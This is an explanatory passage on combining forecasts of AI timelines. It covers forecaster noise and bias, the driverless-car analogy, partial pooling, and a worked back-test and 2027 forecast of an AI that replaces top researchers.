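Using the performance weights in full would give 76%, so after ten outcomes the rule moves the forecast only about a fifth of the way there in log odds. If several sources share most of their evidence, the planner should first put them into one group and set k to the number of groups.

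### Bias, information and noise

The additive model treats everything a source gets wrong as bias or random error. But when a source knows almost nothing and always gives the base rate, its error comes from missing information, and its reports barely change when x does. In 2021 Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published a model that separates missing information from bias and random error.

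Like the overlapping-information model, it assumes that an event happens if the total of many small pieces of evidence is positive. Each forecaster responds to a signal. The part of the signal that varies with the true total is information, the part that varies for unrelated reasons is noise, and a steady lean is bias. The forecaster treats the whole signal as information, so noise makes forecasts too extreme. Given many forecasts and their outcomes, the model can estimate all three for a group of people.

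For example, suppose half of all events happen, and an unbiased forecaster sees 40% of the evidence but responds to an equal amount of noise. Her average Brier score is 0.237, hardly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she halves the variance of the noise, her score improves to 0.214. To get the same improvement without reducing the noise, she would need to see about 55% of the evidence.

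Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers applied the model to the US intelligence agency's forecasting tournaments, where training people in probability, putting them in teams, and selecting the best as superforecasters had each improved accuracy. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, which played a large part in all three, and the rest came from less bias and more information. Superforecasters seem to do better largely because they react more consistently to the news, and only partly because they know more.

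Superforecasters' advantage should be smaller when a planner compares two large groups than when she compares two individuals, because averaging enough ordinary forecasts removes their independent noise. Superforecasters therefore deserve less extra weight in the group comparison. Some advantage remains because averaging doesn't remove shared noise. If thousands of people overreact to the same impressive video, their overreaction is noise in the model, but it stays in the average.

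Consistency keeps a forecaster from reacting to irrelevant news, but a consistent forecaster may still not know how quickly language models are improving. This may help explain why superforecasters thought an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad was so unlikely.

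## Whether lessons from driverless cars apply to general AI

Nine promises about driverless cars had a median delay ratio of 2.5. Applying that ratio to an AI executive's "two years" would give five. This correction could make a forecast years too late if driving is a poor guide to AI, but AI executives don't have nearly as long a record of their own to use instead.

### Why driving might be a good guide

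In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that the AI industry felt a lot like the self-driving industry of 2018. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans, and Lee thought large-scale use was close. Eight years later Waymo has about 4,500 vehicles of all makes. Both industries attracted investors with ambitious timelines and impressive demonstrations. But the similar mood is only weak evidence that AI will also be late, because people also get excited about technologies that arrive on time.

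Andrej Karpathy's argument about rare failures is better. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the October 2025 interview where he described the march of nines, he said that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does serious harm. He included serious software because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel pointed out that people make a bad mistake while driving only about once in seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release.

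The faster an agent works, the more often it will make disastrous mistakes. An agent that makes one per 14,000 hours of human work, or seven years, will make one every 58 days if it works around the clock at ten times human speed.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. A similar loop let the game-playing program AlphaZero master chess in hours, but cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI agents that book travel or serve customers, since companies can't let them learn from thousands of expensive mistakes. That seems right for work that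 an agent can learn only on real customers, but programmers can let an agent make thousands of mistakes on a copy of their code.

### Why software might be different

A car has to be safe on its first public trip, whereas a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can still be useful to someone who checks its answers. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* argues that driving software must meet much higher standards than language models do, because its failures endanger everyone on the road. Caution also caused some of the delay in deploying driverless cars. Semafor attributes Google's slow expansion to the risk that people would judge its cars against perfection. It cites a 2017 RAND report, which estimated that releasing cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting for much safer ones, could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths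 over three decades.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost about a dozen bets on driverless cars but still doubts that they are a good guide to general AI. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he concludes that he should have given this a 30–40% chance instead of 60%. But he thinks driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Software engineers can write tests and reread their work, while drivers make snap judgements that they can't take back. Karpathy's example of leaked data is a fair objection for code that goes live without review, but not for most code.

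Christiano also noticed that engineers and executives disagreed about cars. The three people he knew who worked on self-driving thought even odds were crazy. In AI, the researchers he most respected thought his own forecast, a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, was too low. If that difference is typical, AI executives' dates have the support of their engineers, which carmakers' dates lacked. However, three acquaintances are a tiny sample, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers.

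Measured rates of progress differ too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used reports from owners and tracking apps to estimate how long a Tesla could drive before its owner had to take over. That time doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons in mathematics, science questions and software doubled every two to six months. At Tesla's rate, cutting the failure rate on a fixed trip to a tenth would take five and a half years. If software horizons double every four months and METR's fitted curve holds at high reliability, the same cut on a fixed software task would take about 15 months. The march of nines, in which each extra nine of reliability requires such a cut, would then be a much shorter delay for software than for driving. The driving data are rough, however, and leave out Waymo, which METR thought was probably far ahead.

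Karpathy's own experience shows how quickly a gap can close. In October 2025 he expected agents to need about a decade of work. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though he added that there were "a number of asterisks". His forecast could still be right, because it was about agents that could do an employee's whole job. But driverless cars never made a similar jump within two months.

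AI can also help build its successors, as METR found at Anthropic, whereas a better self-driving car contributes little to the design of the next one.

In 2019 Brooks called driving a lower bound on human-level intelligence, because any machine with human-level abilities should be able to drive. That may be true, but AI could still master other hard tasks before driving. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, but nobody had a Level 5 car. Christiano's explanation is that humans evolved to see and react quickly, so driving could easily be as hard for a machine as science.

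### Who was too early and who was too late

Executives expected driverless cars too early, and many forecasters expected AI mathematics too late. This comparison can't settle the dispute alone, because it changes both the technology and the people making the forecast. Separating the two gives four groups:

| | Driving | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and other insiders | Years too early | Months too early, or about right |
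| Outside forecasters | Usually too early | Usually too late, by decades for research mathematics |

Insiders expected earlier dates than outsiders in both columns, so it matters who makes the forecast. But both groups' errors shift in the same direction between driving and software, so the technology matters too. A forecaster who moved every AI date later because of the errors about driving would make the outsiders' forecasts about mathematics even less accurate.

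The top row is less clear than it looks, because most of the executives' software claims that we can grade had deadlines within two years and haven't had time to be many years late. Todd found that developments the executives expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That is a delay ratio of 1 to 3, which includes the 2.5 for driverless cars.

### Cost of failure, ease of checking and equipment

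If the case against the analogy is right, forecasts should be too early for tasks where failure is costly, checking is slow or the work needs physical equipment, and less so elsewhere. Most of the examples fit:

| Task | Is one failure costly? | Can a computer check the result? | Does it need physical equipment? | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes | No | Yes | Too early |
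| AI-designed drugs in trials | Yes | No | Yes | Too early |
| Replacing radiologists | Yes | Partly | Only existing scanners | Too early |
| Writing 90% of code | Sometimes | Partly | No | Too early |
| Research mathematics | No | Often | No | Too late |
| Hacking contests | No | Yes | No | Too late |
| Playing Angry Birds | No | Yes | No | Too early |

The radiology forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Angry Birds is a clear exception. The game is inexpensive to run and scored automatically, yet AI hadn't mastered it by the date when the researchers thought there was a 90% chance it would have, perhaps because few people were working on it.

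The table has the same problem as the comparison between cars and mathematics, since company leaders made several of the forecasts that were too early and outsiders made the ones that were too late. The persuasion tournament gives a cleaner test because the same superforecasters answered every question. They were too cautious about language models' test scores but too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Those two technologies aren't AI, but the results suggest that the need to build equipment leads forecasters of any kind to predict dates that are too early.

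The three features are harder to tell apart because they usually occur together, but METR's data offer a hint. In early 2025, AI's time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, even though the work needs no special equipment. The horizons for screen-based work were growing at a similar rate, but were about two years behind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) also found that models did much worse on messy, loosely structured tasks. So a planner shouldn't assume that AI will progress in all desk work as it has in mathematics.

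### Ability, product and wide use

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three events as one. An *ability* arrives when a system can do the task reliably enough, a *product* when customers can use it, and *wide use* when it does a large share of the work. The driving forecasts were about different stages:

| Forecast | Stage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in two years | Ability | Nine years late so far |
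| Urmson, 2015: no need for a licence by 2019 | Product | One year late in Phoenix |
| GM, 2017: a driverless taxi service in 2019 | Product | Three years late |
| Brooks, 2018: free choice of pick-up point no earlier than 2032 | Product | Arrived at least seven years sooner |
| Christiano, 2016: rides in ten cities by July 2023 | Product, in many places | Over two years late |
| Krafcik, 2018: a million trips a day by about 2022 | Wide use | About 7% of that in late 2026 |
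| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides by 2021 | Wide use | Nowhere near |

Christiano's bet would have come true around February 2026, when Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the company's tenth metropolitan area, although the four newest were open only to invited riders. That gives a delay ratio of about 1.4 for a forecaster with no product to sell. In July 2023 he gave a new median of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, which was very close. By then a working service existed, so he was forecasting only its expansion.

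A working product can still be a long way from wide use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The company has to pay for those miles as well as for the cars.

Software can skip some of this, because a company can sell a new model to millions of people on the day it is ready. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different.

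The figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite partly support him. Generative AI gained users quickly. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used it. But adoption measured by hours was slow, since the technology assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The driving record is therefore most useful for forecasting widespread use, which requires organisations, customers and laws to change, and less useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do on a computer. A 20-year adoption period offers little reassurance about AI-assisted hacking, for example, because a single attacker with the ability can cause harm.

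### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to accept or reject the analogy completely. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, corrects AI executives' dates with a weighted mean of their own record and the record from other technologies:

ln(correction) = w × ln(own ratio) + (1 − w) × ln(other ratio)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The ratios are typical delay ratios, and n is the number of independent AI claims with known outcomes. On the log scale, σ measures how much claims about one technology differ from each other, and τ measures how much the technologies' averages differ. The weight on the executives' own record starts at zero and approaches 1 as n grows.

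Here is an example with invented numbers. The typical delay ratio is 2.5 for executives in several other technologies and 1.4 for AI executives. Individual claims tend to differ from their technology's average by a factor of 2 (σ = 0.69), and technologies differ from each other by a factor of 1.5 (τ = 0.4), so σ²/τ² is about 3.

| AI claims with outcomes | Weight on AI's own record | Correction | "Two years" becomes |
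|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 4.0 years |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 3.0 years |

The dispute about driving is largely about the size of τ. With six claims, someone who thinks technologies are much alike might halve τ to 0.2 and turn "two years" into 4.1 years, while someone who thinks they have little in common might double it to 0.8 and get 3.0 years. These estimates differ by about a year, much less than the difference between ignoring the driving record and copying it.

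Nobody can measure τ from cars and AI alone, so a forecaster needs records from other technologies, such as drugs, rockets or nuclear power. If driving is the only comparison, it deserves less weight, because driving might be unusual. With τ at 0.4 and six AI claims, this raises the weight on AI's own record from 0.67 to 0.80, and a claim of "two years" becomes 3.1 years.

The ratio calculated from AI claims has to allow for unfulfilled promises, as the carmakers' ratio did, and ten versions of one person's promise should count as roughly one case. Claims about robots and drugs should be grouped separately from claims about code, and the driving record should get more weight in correcting them. This correction applies only to executives and other insiders. Outside forecasters need a correction based on their own errors, which for mathematics would move their dates earlier.

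## Building one combined forecast step by step

Most published reviews of AI forecasts don't combine them into a single number. 80,000 Hours, for example, compares the years by which five groups each gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving.

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2025 | 2026 | See the next models early | Incentive to hype |
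| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology | Inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus, 2025 | 2027 | Practised at near-term questions | Drawn to AI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Practised at near-term questions | Know less about AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record | Drawn to AI |

The review puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. It doesn't give the weights, so nobody can check how it combined the groups. If all five count equally, the mean of their dates is 2032 and the median is 2029, because the superforecasters' 2047 raises only the mean. "Realistic possibility" could mean 10% or 40%, and a planner might act differently on each.

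Epoch AI gave explicit weights to ten forecasts of general or transformative AI, five from models and five from people's judgement, based on eight staff members' ratings of how much they trusted each one. Among the models, half the weight went to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimates when training an AI will use as much computation as brains or evolution did. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety's forecast got the most weight, 40%.

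Epoch took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are right. Strictly, that works only if exactly one of the five models is right. Epoch averaged log odds for the judgement forecasts. The models gave an 8% chance by 2030 and the judgement forecasts gave 25%. The review doesn't combine these two results.

The result depends heavily on whose weights are used. With the staff's average weights, the models' combined forecast is a 27% chance by 2050, but it would be about 16% with one employee's weights and about 41% with another's. Epoch warns that the choice of pooling rule matters even more.

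Neither review adjusts for overlap. Cotra's personal forecast is one of Epoch's five judgements, and she based it on the model that already has half the weight among the models. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, which has its own entry. A commenter on the forum version, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, asked for an easier way to tell how independent the approaches are.

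### A procedure in nine steps

A planner can fill these gaps by writing down each choice as she makes it.

1. Fix the question. Write down the event, the deadline and who will decide whether it happened.
2. Find a base rate before reading anyone's forecast.
3. Translate each source into a probability of that event by that deadline.
4. Correct each source's bias, using outcomes of the same kind of claim. If past errors went both ways, leave the figure alone and widen its range.
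5. Group the sources that share facts, and average within each group first.
6. Weight the groups. Start from equal weights and give a reason for each departure.
7. Pool the groups by averaging log odds, with the base rate as one of the groups. Don't extremise without naming important information that only one group has.
8. Test the result by removing one group at a time, changing the assumed correlation, and trying another pooling rule.
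9. Record the forecast with its date and all its inputs, so that someone can score it.

For the second step, Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Davidson that treats each year of unsuccessful research as a failed trial. The simplest rule of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years without a success, the chance of one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

The rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which Davidson rejects for AI, so its estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

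### A back-test from 1 January 2018

On 1 January 2018, a planner could have asked whether, by the end of 2020, the public would be able to hail a car with nobody at the wheel somewhere in a US metropolitan area, and whether there would be a million driverless taxis. The first happened in October 2020 with Waymo's Phoenix service, and the second is still far from happening.

GM promised a driverless taxi service for 2019, and Musk later promised a million robotaxis for 2020. No flat discount on executive claims gets both right. If a planner trusts both promises equally and applies the same discount, she gives both events the same probability, p. Her average Brier score is then ((1 − p)² + p²)/2, which is at least 0.25 whatever the discount.

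Here are the inputs for the first question:

- Base rate: Google's project was nine years old and had not produced a public driverless service. Laplace's rule gives 3/13, or 23%.
- Companies' promises: GM's date was two years away. Musk's two-year promise of complete autonomy had just expired, so suppose executives take twice as long as they say (a judgement). That gives a median of four years and, on an exponential curve, a 41% chance within three.
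- Companies' road tests: Waymo had reported one takeover per 5,000 miles or so in California in 2016, when Tesla reported one every three miles. Since November 2017, some of its cars near Phoenix had driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Suppose this evidence suggests 65% (a judgement).
- Crowd: the Good Judgment Open forecast of a public Waymo service by July 2018 fell to about 15% that winter. The same chance in each of six half-years gives 62%.
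- Sceptic: Brooks wrote that day that even a restricted service would come no earlier than 2021, which we can again treat as a 10% chance of it coming sooner.

The Metaculus question posted by zavaindar was eight days from resolving "no", but one miss isn't enough to justify correcting other crowd forecasts. Share prices get no weight because too much else affects them.

Forecasting the million taxis requires different evidence. Toyota's Prius took over ten years to reach a million sales, and plug-in cars of all makes took nearly five, so a base rate of 1% for reaching a million within three years seems generous. Waymo had about 600 minivans, and its fleet would have had to grow twelvefold every year to reach a million in that time, which suggests lowering the estimate to 0.1%.

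Tesla had a quicker route to a million taxis, because Musk had said in 2016 that owners would be able to rent out their self-driving cars. If Tesla had a 10% chance of solving autonomy by 2020, and then a 20% chance of having a million cars available as taxis, the combined probability is 2%. Brooks expected taxi services in ten cities no earlier than 2025, which makes a million taxis by 2020 very unlikely, say 0.5%. These probabilities are all judgements.

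| Group | Public rides by end of 2020 | A million taxis by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 23% | 1% |
| Companies (two figures averaged) | 53% | 0.45% |
| Crowd | 62% | No forecast |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.5% |
| Combined, equal weights | 33% | 0.6% |
| What happened | Yes | No |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.00004 |

The average score is 0.22, slightly better than any flat discount could achieve. But the combined forecast was on the wrong side of 50% for the first question, and almost all of the improvement came from the second, where simple arithmetic about fleet sizes would have been enough. Still, a one-in-three chance would have given a planner reason to prepare for driverless taxis.

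Giving the road tests half of the total weight would raise the first forecast from 33% to 47%. That looks like an improvement because we now know that Waymo succeeded, but in 2018 it would have been hard to justify ignoring so much of the other evidence.

Hindsight affects the back-test in other ways too. Musk didn't promise a million taxis until April 2019, so few people would have thought of asking that question in 2018. These two questions make a good contrast only because we know how they turned out. The 65% for Waymo's road tests also comes from someone who knows the answer. The crowd may not have settled at 15% until shortly after New Year. A fair test would need dozens of questions, chosen by someone who didn't know the outcomes.

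### An AI that replaces the best researchers by the end of 2027

This example forecasts whether a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher" by 31 December 2027, about 13 months away. Lifland and colleagues use the term for an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. An outside evaluator with access to the company's unreleased models will decide by the end of March 2028 whether this happened. The forecast illustrates the method, and most of its inputs are judgements that another person could reasonably change.

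Laplace's rule gives two base rates. If we count 70 years from 1956, when AI became a recognised field, the chance in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If we count 14 years from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, it is 1/16, or 6%. A judgement of 3% lies between them.

#### Analysts who used METR's report

Lifland and colleagues say that such an AI will "likely" arrive in 2027, without giving a percentage. Suppose they mean 60%. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, measurable progress has run at about 75% of the pace in their earlier AI 2027 scenario. If the new forecast is too fast by the same amount, its probability falls to

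1 − 0.4^0.75 = 0.50

This correction is debatable, because Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months *ahead* of the same scenario. Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If we judge that there is a 10% chance of a slowdown that prevents the event, the probability falls from 50% to 45%.

A week later, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the probability "under 50%" but "not so far under", which might mean 40%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to this AI by the end of 2028, assuming the world did nothing to slow down.

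In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have updated too quickly. He at first endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

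He also doubts the staff's estimates of their own productivity. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, his calculations imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep using current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

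This is a good reason to distrust the largest self-reports. It's weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers may get more from their models than OpenAI's researchers do. Lorica also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli doesn't give a probability for this event, so 15% is a guess at his view.

All three forecasts respond to the same report, so they form one group. Averaging 45%, 40% and 15% in log odds gives 31%.

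#### Executives

OpenAI's roadmap schedules a fully autonomous AI researcher for early 2028. If that means March, it is about 16 months away. Todd's results for company leaders imply a delay ratio between 1 and 3. Multiplying the 16 months by a middle value of 1.7 gives a median of 27 months from now.

The chance within 13 months then depends heavily on the choice of probability distribution. An exponential gives 28%, while a lognormal with 80% of delay ratios between 1 and 3 gives 4%. Averaging the two in log odds gives 12%.

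Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). AGI is a broader goal than automating AI research, but both executives' dates fall after the deadline even before any correction for delay.

#### The crowd and an event contract

The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is April 2030. A lognormal curve through that date and the lower quartile of March 2028, which comes from a slightly older listing, gives 21% by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the deadline is 40% if such a system arrives in time and 10% if it doesn't (both judgements). The translated forecast is

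0.40 × 0.21 + 0.10 × 0.79 = 0.16

Solflare listed an undated price of 26% for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2028. Applying the same two judgements lowers that to 18%. The average is 17%. Metaculus's errors on AI have gone in both directions, so this figure needs no correction.

A contract on AI research itself would be much better, but Alexander points out that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A popular AI contract can be far from what a planner wants to know. Before Anthropic's share offering, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. That is little evidence about AI research, so it gets no weight. It was also a rough forecast of the valuation itself, since buying "yes" on all seven ranges would have cost about $1.11, although only one could pay out its $1.

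#### Benchmarks and tests of real work

METR's best time horizon was 27 hours in November. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports using this recent, faster trend. Three of the four measures it examined, including METR's, show strong evidence that progress has sped up compared with a straight line through the data since 2023.

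Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace the best researchers, so a 20% chance that 350 hours (about nine working weeks) would be enough is a judgement. The best researchers often work on projects for longer than that, and horizons on companies' real work seem to be a tenth or less of those on METR's tests.

The closest thing to a demonstration is Epoch's November test on its own employees' work, in which no model met the staff standard on any task. Suppose that result had a 60% chance if a superhuman researcher will arrive by the deadline, and a 90% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers the forecast from 20% to 14%.

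#### Surveyed researchers

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. A 5% chance over ten years is about half a percent over the next 13 months. But researchers had expected one milestone in mathematics to take about 30 years, and it took under two. If AI progresses ten times as fast as the researchers expected, which is a judgement, the chance over the next 13 months is about 5%.

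### The combined figure

| Group | Probability | Weight (judgement) | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who used METR's report | 31% | 0.30 | Recent, and about nearly the same event |
| Crowd and event contract | 17% | 0.20 | Many contributors, but different events |
| Benchmarks and tests of real work | 14% | 0.20 | Measured results, but a loose link to research |
| Executives | 12% | 0.15 | Private knowledge, but also incentives |
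| Base rate | 3% | 0.10 | Protects against errors the other groups share |
| Surveyed researchers | 5% | 0.05 | Three years old, with a poor record on mathematics |

Averaging the log odds with these weights gives 15%. This figure is not extremised (moved further from 50%), because most of the groups have seen the same models and the same news.

The weights are unequal because the base rate and the old survey contain no information about the past two years. Equal weights would give 11%. Keeping the weights in the table but averaging probabilities instead of log odds would give 18%.

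### Removing sources and varying the correlation

Removing one group at a time and rescaling the remaining weights gives these results:

| Group removed | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Analysts who used METR's report | 11% |
| Crowd and event contract | 15% |
| Benchmarks and tests of real work | 16% |
| Executives | 16% |
| Base rate | 18% |
| Surveyed researchers | 16% |

The analysts affect the combined forecast most. Doubling their weight to 0.60 raises it to 21%. The figure assigned to them matters nearly as much as their weight. The combined forecast would be 12% if they all agreed with Tadepalli's assumed 15%, and 21% if they all said 60%. Dropping the 75% correction to Lifland and colleagues' forecast changes the result by less than one percentage point.

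Outside this group, the least certain judgement is how long AI's time horizon must be for it to replace the best researchers. The forecast assumes a 20% chance that 350 hours is enough. Lowering that chance to 5% would reduce the forecast to 12%, and raising it to 50% would increase the forecast to 19%. Better evidence on this point would help the planner more than another executive interview.

Counting the three analysts as separate groups, each with a weight of 0.30 before rescaling, would raise the forecast from 15% to 20%, but only because it would count METR's report three times. The executives' claims may also belong in the analysts' group, since Mowshowitz argues that the report largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Moving OpenAI's roadmap into that group leaves the forecast at 15%.

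To vary the correlation, suppose each group's error has a standard deviation of 1 in log odds (a judgement), and every pair of groups has the same correlation. With the weights fixed, the range of one standard deviation either side of the combined forecast is:

| Correlation between groups | Range around 15% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 22% |
| 0.3 | 8% to 26% |
| 0.6 | 7% to 29% |
| 0.9 | 6% to 32% |

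A correlation of about 0.6 between the errors seems more realistic than zero, since a surprise at one leading company would affect almost every source. Testing the changes one at a time gives 11% to 21%, but 7% to 29% is a better range because the errors are correlated. Even the wider range doesn't account for a mistake in the question itself, such as an evaluator setting a lower bar for "best researchers" than the planner intended.

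### Recording the forecast

The planner should save the 15% forecast, the date, both tables of inputs and the resolution rule. Her Brier score will be 0.72 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. One result won't show whether the method works, so she should also forecast related events that resolve sooner.

One possibility is a question about the measured pace of progress. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, defines a suitable measure called effective compute. It compares two models by how many times more computing a team would have needed to match the later one with the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The team gets about three months to adapt to the extra computing. The planner could forecast how much effective compute will grow in the first half of 2027, then use the result to correct her sources before the main question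 resolves.

She should also lower the main forecast as time passes without the event. If the event's monthly chance is constant and there is no other news, a 15% forecast in December 2026 becomes 7% by the end of June 2027. If the measured pace of progress has doubled again by then, she should raise the forecast instead.
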